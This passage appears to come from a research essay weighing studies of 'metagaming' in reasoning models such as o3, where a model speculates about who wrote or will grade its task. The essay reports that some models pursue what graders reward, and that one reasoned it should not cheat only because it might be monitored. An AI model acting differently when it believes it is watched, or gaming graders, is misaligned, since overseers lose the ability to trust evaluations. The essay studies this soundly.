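One critic argues that the metagaming study reads too much into its transcripts. The definition of metagaming relies on a boundary between the scenario in a task and the world outside it, which only the task's author knows. One author may regard grading as outside the task, while another may expect the model to think about it as part of doing a good job. The model has only the text, so it has to infer what the author meant, and that inference may itself count as metagaming.

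The critic's main example is a question about whether a quoted passage is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The phrase is vague, and a careful person might also wonder who wrote the question and where it came from. Much of the model's supposed metagaming was trying to work this out from memory.

The researchers accept part of this. In the forum discussion, they say a transcript can fit many incompatible accounts of why the model acted as it did, and that reducing it to one story is a bit like reading tea leaves. They say they published the example to show how tangled the reasoning becomes, and they regard metagaming as harmless in itself. But they maintain that other transcripts are clearer. In one, the model reasons that it should not cheat on a task because something may be monitoring it, although the task does not mention monitoring.

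The criticism is a good reason not to infer motives from single transcripts. It is a weaker objection to the finding that metagaming increased, because the tasks were equally vague for early and late checkpoints. It does not apply to the contrastive experiments, which measure behaviour. The critic also accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants.

The critic also distinguishes fixed habits from flexible pursuit of reward. For example, a model may keep using a stock phrase that graders once favoured, even after a user has convincingly explained why it doesn't work. A model that pursued reward flexibly would change its behaviour when it learned something new about the grader. The critic finds mostly fixed habits in everyday use. A frequency or reaction model could describe fixed habits, while flexible pursuit requires something closer to an objective model. The contrastive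 gap tests for flexible pursuit, since a fixed habit would be the same in both copies.

### Could an adaptive curriculum explain the rise?

The two studies show that models form explicit hypotheses about who set a task or will score it, and that reinforcement learning can make this more common. Neither study reports that o3's training tasks depended on its earlier results. The run may have used an adaptive curriculum, but we can't attribute the increase to feedback between learner and generator without knowing whether it did and comparing it with training on a fixed set of tasks.

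Training on a fixed set could have the same effect, especially if the tasks are ambiguous. Suppose a coding task has two reasonable readings and its hidden tests accept only one. A model that picks a reading at random passes half the time, but it might pass 80% of the time if it inferred which one the test writer intended. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the reasoning that led to the passes. This doesn't require assigning credit across tasks, because the reward arrives within the same task. This explanation also fits the near absence of metagaming on very simple exercises.

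General gains in reasoning may have contributed, since a better reasoner might consider more aspects of a task, including its source. But in the test about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also did not become significantly better at telling evaluations from real use when asked directly, so it seems only to have become more inclined to raise the subject. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them, but concluded that neither adequately explained the growing gap.

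Many of the hypotheses probably came from what the models had learned from text. In the metagaming study, o3 used the word "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation, and more often than "OpenAI". It most likely learned the word from writing by or about Redwood Research. But o3 had presumably learned most of this before the run began, so the knowledge alone can't explain why such reasoning became more common during the run.

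Researchers could isolate the effect of an adaptive curriculum by training two copies of the same checkpoint. The first would receive tasks chosen based on its own results, and the second would receive the same tasks in a random order. If metagaming rose equally in both, adaptation would not be the cause. If it rose more in the first copy, the researchers would still need to check what the model had learned about the generator, because the order of difficulty alone might have changed how it reasoned. They could ask each copy to forecast its next task from a record of its recent results, then change the generator's objective and see whether the forecasts changed to match.
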